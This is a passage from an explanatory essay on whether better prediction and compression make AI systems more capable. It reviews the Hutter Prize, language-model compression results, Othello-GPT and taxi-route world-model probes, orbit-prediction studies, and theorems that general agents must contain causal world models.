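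$$a^* = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $h$ is the history so far. With two actions per cycle, Self-AIXI compares two values, however far ahead it looks. (Each value is still an average over many possible futures.) *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

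This can lead to good long-term plans because the agent's behaviour and its predictions can improve each other. Suppose a prize worth 10 lies behind two doors, and staying outside is worth 3. The agent predicts that, once past the first door, it would open the second only 20% of the time and otherwise leave with nothing. Going through the first door is then worth 2, so the agent stays outside. But if it ever reached the second door, it would open it, because 10 is more than 0. After doing this a few times, it would predict a higher chance of opening the second door, and once that chance passed 30%, it would go in.

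But the agent in this example never reaches the second door unless something makes it explore. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) reports that Self-AIXI matches AIXI's value under suitable assumptions but still has to explore enough to learn about its environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) argues that some of the assumptions in the 2023 proof are unjustified, and credits Wyeth with noticing this in 2025. It gives the agent a small, fixed chance of acting at random and proves that the agent's behaviour then eventually becomes close to optimal. The same paper introduces AIQI, an agent that also chooses the action with the highest predicted value but has no model of its environment.

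These newer designs reduce the planning half of the problem to a kind of prediction, but they don't make the prediction any easier. An agent that averages over every computable environment is still impossible to run, and one that averages over context trees would miss the same patterns as MC-AIXI-CTW.

### Training networks on random programs

Neural networks offer a much larger class of models than context trees. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to imitate Solomonoff's predictor. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time.

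Training networks on the output of random programs should work in principle because that output follows Solomonoff's prior. A network with the lowest possible log loss on such data would make the same predictions as Solomonoff's method. The experiment had to be much smaller, with at most 256 symbols of output per program. The networks' weights were also fixed after training, so they had to learn within each sequence.

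Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five types of network in three sizes. Larger networks generally had lower log loss. Loss rose with the length of the program that generated the sequence, as the theory suggests. All the networks beat a benchmark based on those program lengths, though Grau-Moya and colleagues call it loose.

In a separate experiment, they trained networks on data from random suffix trees, for which context-tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest Transformer, the type of network used in language models, matched its predictions. The largest LSTM, an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, came very close. So ordinary training on log loss can produce the same averaging over trees that Veness and colleagues programmed by hand. This is good evidence for the practical claim, at least on a problem whose ideal solution is known.

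The evidence for broad generality is weaker. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks only on random programs, then tested them on 15 other tasks, including arithmetic and reversing strings. The Transformers did best, but their gain in accuracy was small. LSTMs transferred better to the suffix-tree data. When the sequences were four times as long as those in training, the Transformers failed, while the LSTMs did better. An ideal predictor would improve with a longer history, so this is an important difference between the networks and the theory.

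Random programs are also an inefficient source of useful training data. A random program could in principle play chess or print Shakespeare, but the chance of drawing one that does is negligible. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that sampling can favor interesting programs without losing universality, as long as every program keeps some chance of being drawn. In the programming language they used, a better sampling method increased the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. Mathematically, changing these probabilities amounts to choosing a different reference machine. They also note that the training data of language models already suits human tasks, because people wrote it.

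The networks in this study only predict, so the study doesn't show whether they would be accurate enough for a planner. They can represent many more patterns than context trees can, but have much weaker guarantees. Veness and colleagues could describe the environments in which their predictor was certain to converge, whereas Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal.

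The two-part design works in practice, since MC-AIXI-CTW learned poker and simple mazes without knowing their rules. Its performance seems to depend mainly on which patterns its predictor can represent and learn from a reasonable amount of data. AIXI doesn't have this limit because it includes every computable environment, but anyone building an agent has to choose a smaller class, and the theory gives little guidance on which one.

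## Do better compressors turn out to be more capable?

The weak point of MC-AIXI-CTW was its predictor. If lower log loss reliably made an agent more capable, people could improve agents like this one just by compressing better, and compressed file sizes would measure progress towards AGI. Since 2006, Hutter has offered his own money to anyone who sets a new record for compressing a file of Wikipedia text. He does this because, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, "being able to compress well is closely related to acting intelligently".

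### A prize for small files

Entrants to the Hutter Prize compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. They submit a compressor and the archive it produces, which must be a program that prints the whole file when run with no input. The score is the combined size of the compressor and archive. An entry that lowers the record from $L$ bytes to $S$ earns €500,000 × $(L-S)/L$, provided the improvement is at least 1%.

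If program size didn't count, an entrant could hide the entire file inside the program and claim to have compressed it to nothing. Counting it also connects the contest to the theory, because every winning archive is a program that prints enwik9. Each record therefore lowers the known upper bound on the file's Kolmogorov complexity, though nobody can compute how far below that bound the true value lies.

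As of April 2026, the latest award had gone to Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll. Their program, fx2-cmix, brought the total down to 110,793,128 bytes in September 2024 and earned them €7,950. That is 0.89 bits per character, below the roughly 1 bit that Legg's thesis gave for people guessing English text, but fx2-cmix could not pass for a person. The comparison favors fx2-cmix because enwik9 is full of repetitive markup that is much easier to predict than prose. Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, also claimed only that *ideal* text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, and nobody knows how close 0.89 bits per character is to ideal.

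The record fell by only 5% between July 2019 and September 2024, while OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The limits on computing probably explain most of this mismatch. Each program must finish in about 50 hours on an ordinary processor, with at most 10 GB of memory and no graphics processor (GPU), so it has to process about 5,500 characters per second. A language model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 GB. It would not fit in memory, and the model alone would be more than a hundred times the size of the record. Even some specialised compressors exceed these limits. One version of cmix, the program on which Orav and Knoll built theirs, needed 31 GB of memory and about a week in Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which ranks programs on the same file without the limits.

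Entrants therefore improve their programs in other ways. *cmix-obias*, a later submission, made the code 76% faster and used the time saved for a larger neural network. It includes only 23,002 bytes of weights trained in advance. *fx2-cmix* changed the order of the Wikipedia articles and added a transformation designed for Wikipedia's format. The rules allow such tuning, and they even allow a compressor that fails on every other file. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, thinks recent entries are probably overfitted to enwik9 and asks whether they are learning syntax, meaning or just formatting.

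### What the model's own size does to the score

Delétang and colleagues tested much larger models than the prize allows. They used DeepMind's Chinchilla models to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of ImageNet photographs, and recorded speech from LibriSpeech. They cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Each model's weights stayed fixed, so it could adapt only to what came earlier in the same piece.

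According to the paper's abstract, the largest model, Chinchilla 70B, compressed the image patches to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. The paper's table gives 48.0% and 21.0%. On either set of figures, the model beat PNG (58.5%) and FLAC (30.3%), formats designed for images and audio. Chinchilla had trained on web pages, books and code. Those web pages could have included some images or sound encoded as text, but Delétang and colleagues consider this unlikely.

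The figures below come from the paper's table. Each is the compressed size as a percentage of the original, and only the last column includes the compressor's own size. LZMA2 is the method the 7-Zip file compressor uses. The small Transformer was trained only on Wikipedia.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
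| Small Transformer (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla 1B | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla 7B | 10.2 | 54.7 | 23.6 | 1,410.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Adding the model's size to the compressed size reverses the ranking. Chinchilla 70B has seventy billion parameters at two bytes each, or 140 GB, so a gigabyte of text becomes about 140 GB. The small Transformer becomes the best text compressor in the table, although it more than doubles the size of images and speech. Chinchilla 70B saves about 15 bytes per 100 bytes of text compared with LZMA2, so it would need to compress roughly a terabyte of similar text before the savings equaled the size of its weights.

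The adjusted figures are the right ones for anyone who wants to send a file. They also show that Chinchilla is not a short explanation of those three gigabytes. But the raw figures are better evidence on whether a model trained on text learns something general about prediction. The image patches were almost certainly not in Chinchilla's weights, so the model had to infer each patch's regularities from its first few hundred bytes. The raw figure for Wikipedia is weaker evidence, because Wikipedia was part of the training data and the model may have memorised some of it.

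### Rae's way of counting

In his 2023 talk "Compression for AGI", Jack Rae argued that a large model's weights need not count toward the compressed size. Sender and receiver can start with the same untrained network and the same training program. The sender encodes the first stretch of text using the network's predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both train their copies on it before moving on to the next stretch. The two copies stay identical, so the sender never has to transmit the weights. The compressed size is the size of the training program plus the log loss summed over training. For example, if a model trains on a trillion tokens with an average loss of 2 bits per token, about 4 terabytes of text compress to 250 GB, however many parameters the model has.

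Information theorists call this *prequential coding*. Delétang and colleagues mention it but found that it required too much computation for their models, since the receiver has to repeat the whole training run. Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) used it to compress enwik9 to 105.39 MB with a Transformer of 163 million parameters. Storing the trained weights at two bytes each would have taken 326 MB, about three times the size of the whole archive. The archive instead contains a 4.33 MB starter model, which the receiver expands and trains while unpacking the text. According to Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, compressing the file took two data-centre GPUs more than seven days, and restoring it took as long again.

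Even here, larger models did not always compress better. A model of 267 million parameters did slightly worse than one of 188 million, because a gigabyte of text is too little to train it well. A larger starter model cut the compressed text to 99.17 MB, but its weights took up more space than it saved. By 19 November 2026, twelve programs ranked above tufazip, and all of them combined a Transformer with hand-designed prediction methods, so on one gigabyte of text, learning alone still does worse than learning plus human engineering. One of the twelve, cmix-neif 2.0, reached 89.35 MB in about 49 hours on four processor cores. That looks close to the Hutter Prize's limits, but Tom's Hardware reports no award.

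Rae was interested in far larger amounts of data, where a slow start hardly matters. Like Solomonoff, he relied on Occam's razor, so he counted anything that lowers the total compressed length as progress towards AGI, including a larger network or a better training method. He also conceded that modelling every pixel of an image may waste a great deal of computation, and that some useful information does not exist in any data set until an agent acts to get it. The second is a large concession because it leaves room for sequential decision making, the other half of Hutter's theory.

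### Why compressing one thing might help with another

Rae explained why a good compressor should predict more data of the same kind, but it is less obvious why predicting web pages should help a model pass an exam. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an explanation in his August 2023 Berkeley talk "An Observation on Generalization". *Supervised* learning uses examples labelled with the right answers, and theorists can prove that a network that does well on enough of them will do well on new ones. *Unsupervised* learning uses only raw data, and Sutskever said that for years he had seen no comparable reason for it to help with a task chosen later.

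His answer was to imagine compressing two data sets together. If $C$ is the compressed size under a good enough compressor, then, apart from a small constant,

$$C(X \text{ and } Y) \;\le\; C(X) + C(Y)$$

and the saving measures what the two have in common. Suppose $X$ is a million photographs of cats and dogs, and $Y$ is a list of labels for a thousand of them. On its own, the list costs about 1,000 bits if the animals are equally common. But a compressor that has already found that the photographs fall into two groups needs only one more bit to say which group is "cat", plus a few for the odd ones out. Cheap labels are the same thing as accurately predicted labels, so compressing the photographs has done most of the work of learning to classify them.

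Sutskever described the ideal compressor as one that leaves no regret, meaning that if the photographs contain anything that helps predict the labels, no other method could have made much better use of it. Such a compressor would reach the data's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. No computer can calculate that length, but he suggested that training a large neural network is a practical search for short programs. As evidence he pointed to iGPT, an OpenAI network that learned to predict the next pixel of an image. A simple classifier using the network's internal features reached 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. He admitted that his theory did not explain why the features came in a form that a simple classifier could use so well.

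The argument is sound for the ideal compressor, but actual networks can miss what matters and still compress almost as well. Chinchilla 70B compresses image patches to 48% of their original size, or about 7,900 bits each. Identifying which of a thousand categories a photograph belongs to takes 10 bits. A network could therefore learn nothing about the categories and have a log loss only about 0.1% higher than one that had learned them perfectly. An ideal compressor would make every possible saving, including those 10 bits. A network with limited capacity may lower its log loss more by learning about the texture of grass instead.

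### Bits per character and test scores

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared how well 31 public language models from a range of organisations compressed recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers with their average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. In each area the models lay close to a straight line, with a correlation of around −0.95 between bits per character and score. Compression therefore accounts, statistically, for about 90% of the variation in score.

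This impressive result makes compression a useful check on benchmarks, since new text is easy to collect and hard to cheat on. But it doesn't show that better compression causes higher scores. Models with more parameters and more training tend to compress better and answer more questions, so scale could explain both. Most of the models were also Transformers trained on similar web data, and data that helps a model predict new web pages also contains the facts in the benchmarks, sometimes even the questions. Huang and colleagues used recent text, which made it unlikely that a model had memorised what it was compressing, but this didn't address benchmark questions that had leaked into training. Compression could also rank nearly equal models poorly despite correlating highly with scores across models that range from weak to strong.

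The linear relationship between compression and capability does not extend to classical compressors. On enwik9, fx2-cmix achieves 0.89 bits per character and Chinchilla 1B achieves 0.90, yet only Chinchilla has general knowledge it can use to answer questions. fx2-cmix adapts to the file over all billion characters, whereas Chinchilla processed 2,048 bytes at a time and had to rely on what it had learned beforehand. So bits per character seems to indicate ability only among systems that learned in roughly the same way.

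Developers also knowingly give up some compression to get a more useful model. A language model's *tokeniser* divides text into tokens before the model processes it. In a test by Delétang and colleagues, a Transformer with 38 million parameters compressed enwik9 to 6.4% of its original size using single characters as tokens, but only to 9.0% using a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. Most language models use large vocabularies because longer tokens let them process more text at once.

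### Equal loss, unequal skill

A cleaner experiment compares models with the same loss to see whether they are equally capable. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie, Li and Ma, 2023) did this using simplified data sets on which a model could reach the lowest possible loss. Models that had all reached it still differed in how well they learned new tasks afterwards. Training for longer improved them even though the loss had stopped falling. Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss, and the choice of training algorithm also mattered. The better models lay in flatter regions, where small changes to their weights hardly affected the loss.

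Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained language models of several sizes on varying amounts of the same data and found that models with equal loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On some tests, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then improved steadily.

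The two results can be reconciled. Du and colleagues kept the data and training method fixed and studied models whose loss could still fall. Under those conditions, loss is a very good guide to ability. Liu and colleagues studied models whose loss could fall no further, where other properties of training determine which of many equally good predictors results. Builders of a new system usually change the data, architecture and training method together, so they can't assume that two models with the same loss will be equally capable. Lower log loss is therefore good evidence of progress, but not a sufficient target on its own.

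### What a model forgets

One possible reason is that models with similar losses keep different information. *Lossy compression* permanently discards some of the data to make a file much smaller. An MP3, for example, drops sounds that people can't hear. Conklin argues in *I am, myself, a lossy compression* that a language model's weights are a lossy compression of its training text, since they reduce tens of terabytes to gigabytes. Because the model is trained to predict the next token, it keeps information that helps with this prediction and drops the rest.

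Information theory has a precise version of this trade-off, called the *information bottleneck*. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ what the model has to predict, and $T$ the model's internal summary of $X$. The best summary minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets how much predictive information is worth. The first term penalises the summary for every detail it keeps. The second rewards it for the details that help to predict $Y$. In the paper that Conklin's essay accompanies, *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), he and his colleagues report that pretraining brings models close to the best possible trade-off. They also report that how close a model comes, together with what information it keeps, predicts its benchmark scores, even across different families of models.

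This is compatible with using the same model for lossless compression. Where the weights have lost a detail, the model gives it a lower probability, and arithmetic coding uses extra bits to restore it. Conklin's further claim that lossless formats memorise, whereas lossy ones have to generalise, is true of a raw recording but too strong in general. To make a file much smaller than gzip can, a lossless compressor has to find structure that different parts of the file share, and it has to encode the noise as well.

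His account is more damaging to the idea that better compressors are always more capable. What a model should forget depends on its purpose. An MP3 of a dog whistle, for example, might lose the whole sound because the format is designed for human hearing. After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further to give answers that people prefer. Conklin describes this as changing $Y$, so that the model drops information that was useful only for continuing raw text. The model can then get worse at compressing web pages while becoming a better assistant. Huang and colleagues tested only models from before this stage, so their straight line is little evidence about finished products.

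### Solving puzzles by compressing them

In the studies above, researchers trained models to compress data and then tested them. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu instead tried using compression to solve the test problems directly. They chose ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change that follows a hidden rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, and each has a different rule.

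CompressARC, the system described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, starts each puzzle with a small, untrained neural network of about 76,000 parameters and trains it only on that puzzle. The aim is to find the shortest self-contained program that prints the puzzle. Training therefore reduces the number of bits needed to specify the network and its inputs, plus the bits needed to correct mistakes in the grids it prints. The answer grid is missing, so it needs no corrections, and the network fills it in with whatever its short description of the other grids implies. If every example turns a picture into its mirror image, the mirroring rule takes fewer bits to encode than the separate pixels of each grid, and a network that has learned this rule will mirror the new picture too.

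CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and about a third of the easier training puzzles. At the time, networks trained only on ARC puzzles had reached 40.3%, and systems based on large language models had reached 87.5%. ARC Prize, which runs the competition, gave the work third place in its 2025 paper awards. Liao and Gu take the result as evidence that lossless compression while solving a problem "is sufficient to produce intelligent behavior".

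Solving one puzzle in five with no examples except the puzzle's own is remarkable, but the result depended on the network's design as well as on compression. Liao and Gu built the network to treat a grid the same way if someone rotates it, flips it or swaps its colours. Such choices give certain rules short descriptions, as the reference machine does in Hutter's theory. They suit ARC puzzles because Liao and Gu knew what those puzzles were like.

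AlexNot, a 2026 system with no neural network, relies on similar knowledge. It evolves small programs and keeps those that reproduce the examples accurately and briefly, as Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Hand-written pattern-matchers, which use ideas such as movement and counting, guide what it tries. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test. It used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035.

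Case and Danger call this score "on par" with the top three in the 2025 competition. ARC Prize lists the winners' scores as 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, so AlexNot only just beats the third. The winners also faced a private set of puzzles. AlexNot's low cost is more impressive, since the winners were allowed to spend up to about $0.20 per puzzle. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, AlexNot reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, so the two systems evidently solve somewhat different puzzles.

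One section of Case and Danger's paper is titled "Compression Is Not All You Need", and AlexNot's design illustrates why. Measuring length and accuracy can show which of two programs is the better explanation, but only once both programs exist. AIXI never has to look for programs because its equation already includes all of them, whereas AlexNot has to search for them and would have far too many to try without its pattern-matchers.

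## Does predicting well give a model good enough to plan with?

A planner has to predict what would happen after actions that nobody has taken. The part of a system that makes these predictions is its *world model*. If planning is just another step after prediction, training on log loss has to produce a world model. A low log loss doesn't prove that it has, because the network may instead have learned many shortcuts that work on the training data and fail elsewhere. Researchers have tried to distinguish world models from shortcuts in worlds small enough to know completely.

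### Reading a board out of a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which flips them to the player's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a Transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, with no information about the board or the discs' colours. After training, 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves, down from 93% before. A copy was trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

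To test whether Othello-GPT represented the state of the board, the researchers used a *probe*, a small separate network trained to predict some fact from another network's internal activity. At each layer, Othello-GPT represents the game so far as 512 numbers. From these numbers, the best probe classified squares as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network.

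A network can contain information without using it, so Li and colleagues also altered the network's internal board. They adjusted the 512 numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network continue. They had to repeat the change at several layers, because later layers partly restored the original disc. If the network used its internal board, it should now predict the moves that were legal on the altered one. Over 1,000 positions, it made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. It did just as well on another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach.

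Later work found a simpler way to read the board from the numbers inside the network. Li and colleagues had failed with a *linear* probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of those numbers. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), they failed because the network records discs as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, rather than black or white. With those labels, a linear probe works, and simple vector arithmetic can change the network's record of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a network with a single layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the finding to seven language models.

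Othello-GPT is some of the best evidence for the practical claim. Training on log loss produced an internal representation of the board that nobody had designed. But the main test was whether the model's next move was legal, which requires a much less capable model than planning a whole game does.

### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and the turns between them. One network trained on shortest routes found the shortest possible route for 97% of new pairs of places, and a linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection 91% of the time.

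Vafa and colleagues distrusted such scores because legal next moves can be easy to guess. In their example, a game like Connect 4 has seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A player who picks columns at random, without looking at the board, will almost always make a legal move. It takes a longer sequence of moves to show that the player doesn't know what is on the board.

Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination still ahead. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after each. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and one trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50. The map they drew from the random-walk network's routes included streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would need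 flyovers. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much more accurate.

Detours showed why this matters for planning. The researchers sometimes replaced the network's turn with a random legal one. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route network's rides were valid. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, the figure fell to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so at the 1% rate only about a third of rides would include any detour, and a single detour was apparently enough to make most routes invalid.

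The random-walk network was far more robust, still producing valid routes on 74% of rides when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns. The pattern was the same in Othello, where a network trained on random games coped with forced moves but one trained on championship games failed immediately. The random data sets were also much larger, which may explain part of the difference. But a network trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes broke down about as quickly as the one trained on 2.9 million exact ones. A planner has to consider bad moves to reject them, and records of skilled behaviour rarely show what follows a bad move.

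Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a far better map inside the random-walk network than its routes suggest. They could identify nearly every intersection from the network's internal activity. They could also "teleport" the taxi by subtracting the pattern for one intersection and adding the pattern for another. With this edit, the network gave the correct turn for the new location in 93% of 200 tests, compared with none without it. They also found an internal compass that pointed towards the destination.

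According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network has a good map but sometimes misidentifies its position on it. The patterns for some 4,500 intersections overlap because they share a few hundred dimensions. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the correct intersection can become weaker than the signal for a wrong one. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, success on their detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

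This is a good reply to the charge that the network had no coherent map. It is less reassuring about planning, because the repair required someone who knew where the taxi actually was, and more than a quarter of the rides still failed. The reply also doesn't apply to the shortest-route network. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of the intersections in that network, and it never succeeded on the detour test.

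### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where planets would go, but Newton's law of gravity also covers falling apples and rockets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law. They trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

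They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, using a few correct values. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. A program that searched for a formula to fit the network's answers found a different wrong law for each of five samples. One of them, $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, doesn't involve distance. A simple method given the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law every time.

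Vafa and colleagues also gave a few force values to three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and asked them to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems, the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, and newer models have since replaced all three.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the original study encoded positions. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so neighbouring bins began training as unrelated as distant ones. The network never learned to represent distance accurately, which it would need to do to work out a force. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

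The network then learned different things depending on how many past positions it was given. With only the last two, it represented the gravitational force almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). With 100, it represented the force less well (about 0.9) but represented the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly. This second network had learned Kepler's solution, and it predicted more accurately than the first, which had learned Newton's.

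The result is awkward for the view that lower loss leads to deeper laws. But Kepler's solution was correct for these data. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse, and learning a law of force would not have lowered the log loss. The difference would matter for predicting where a planet would go if a rocket pushed it, but nothing in the training data was like that.

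### Watching and intervening

More data of the same kind can't always settle what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose a barometer reads low on half of all days, and storms come on half of all days overall but on 90% of the days when it reads low. One theory is that the weather moves the needle, and another is that the needle controls the weather. Both can give exactly the same probability to every possible record of readings and storms, so their log loss will be the same however much data we collect. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, the first theory still gives a storm a probability of 50%, while the second gives it 90%.

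Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that how often two things occur together does not, in general, reveal which causes which. The order of events or a third variable may show the direction, but not always. Solomonoff's preference for short programs isn't a reliable guide either, since the true theory might be the longer one.

AIXI can test cause and effect by acting and seeing what happens. A network that learns only from recorded data has to rely on other people's interventions. Its data may contain many of these, including reports of controlled experiments, so training on text can teach it a lot about cause and effect. But records of actions can also mislead. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, and the records leave out how ill each patient looked, an excellent predictor will associate the drug with death. A planner that treated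 this association as the drug's effect might withhold a medicine that works.

Richens and Everitt prove that sufficiently robust agents need causal knowledge. In their theorem, the agent learns how its environment has changed, for example that someone has fixed one variable or added noise to another, and then makes a decision. If it decides optimally after every such change, including random mixtures of them, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its success.

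The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the agent takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one half, and an experimenter leaves the weather alone with probability $q$ and otherwise forces it to rain. The overall chance of rain is $qp + (1-q)$, where $p$ is the natural chance. If the agent stops taking the umbrella once $q$ passes 0.625, then $p$ must be 0.2. More complex mixtures of interventions reveal how the variables affect one another. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

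The theorem assumes that the agent makes good decisions across a huge range of changes and knows about all of them. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as taking an umbrella, and not those that do, such as treating a patient.

### What a general agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents whose actions do change the world. Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Its rules never change, and the agent can always get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal made up of at most $n$ steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. It succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. An outsider who can observe its choices for different goals can then estimate the probability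 $P$ that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate with an unknown probability. The outsider asks the agent to pull it 100 times and get either at most $k$ openings or more than $k$. The agent must commit to one of these goals with its first action, and a competent agent picks the more likely one. If its choice switches when $k$ is about 30, the lever must open the gate about 30% of the time.

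If an outcome has a 50% chance, an agent that does at least 90% as well as possible on goals of 101 steps can misjudge that chance by at most 0.075. With 1,001 steps, the limit falls to 0.024, and even an agent that does only 10% as well as possible can be off by at most 0.071. But if an action has a one in a thousand chance of disaster, the first agent's estimate could be off by nearly five times the true probability, so it may have learned nothing about the danger.

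Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next state need not contain a world model. The need for a model comes from having to plan sequences of actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that can't see everything or that act partly at random, and to less general agents. Acting at random might have let an agent do without a world model, just as a randomised test for prime numbers can use simpler mathematics than a deterministic one.

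These theorems suggest that even a very general agent can't avoid the difficulty of modelling its world. They support the two-part view by showing that one of its parts is necessary. But they show that a competent agent must have a model, whereas Legg claims that a good predictor leads to competence. They don't show that training on log loss produces the right model, or that an agent with the right model can plan with it.

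An outsider can work out the probabilities from the agent's choices, but this does not show that the agent contains anything like a simulator, because it might choose its actions by a method that never calculates those probabilities. The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which excludes the permanent mistakes that made AIXI fail.

### Whether an agent has to predict everything

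Because the theorem covers such a wide range of goals, it requires an accurate model of the whole environment. An agent with fewer goals can ignore most of the world, as the kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness could ignore its guests' remarks about the weather.

Engineers often train a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, then judge the whole system by the reward it earns. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Nathan Lambert and colleagues found that better predictions did not always bring more reward. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, they altered a model so that it predicted about as well as before but controlled the cart much worse.

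Suppose two models of a city each predict where a taxi will be after each of a million moves. The first gives the right intersection a probability of 0.999 every time, for a total log loss of about 1,440 bits. The second is certain and correct about every street except the only bridge, where it gives the right answer a probability of 0.001. If the taxi crosses the bridge ten times, the second model's log loss is about 100 bits, far lower than the first's. But a planner that uses the second model will avoid the bridge and never reach the other side of the river. This is a problem only for models that have to make errors somewhere, so a perfect predictor would not have it.

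Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave a precise account of what a planner can afford to ignore in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A planner uses its model to calculate what an action is worth:

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $v(s')$ is the value of the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* if, for every policy and every way of valuing states that the agent needs to consider, they give the same result when averaged over the policy's actions. If a door leads to either a red room or a blue room and both are worth 10, a model can confuse the two rooms without harm.

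But if a new task offers a reward only in the blue room, that model is useless. Grimm and colleagues showed that as the set of policies and values grows, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. This fits with Richens and colleagues' theorem. An agent's model can leave out most of the world if its designers know what the agent will have to do, but artificial general intelligence is supposed to handle tasks nobody has chosen in advance.

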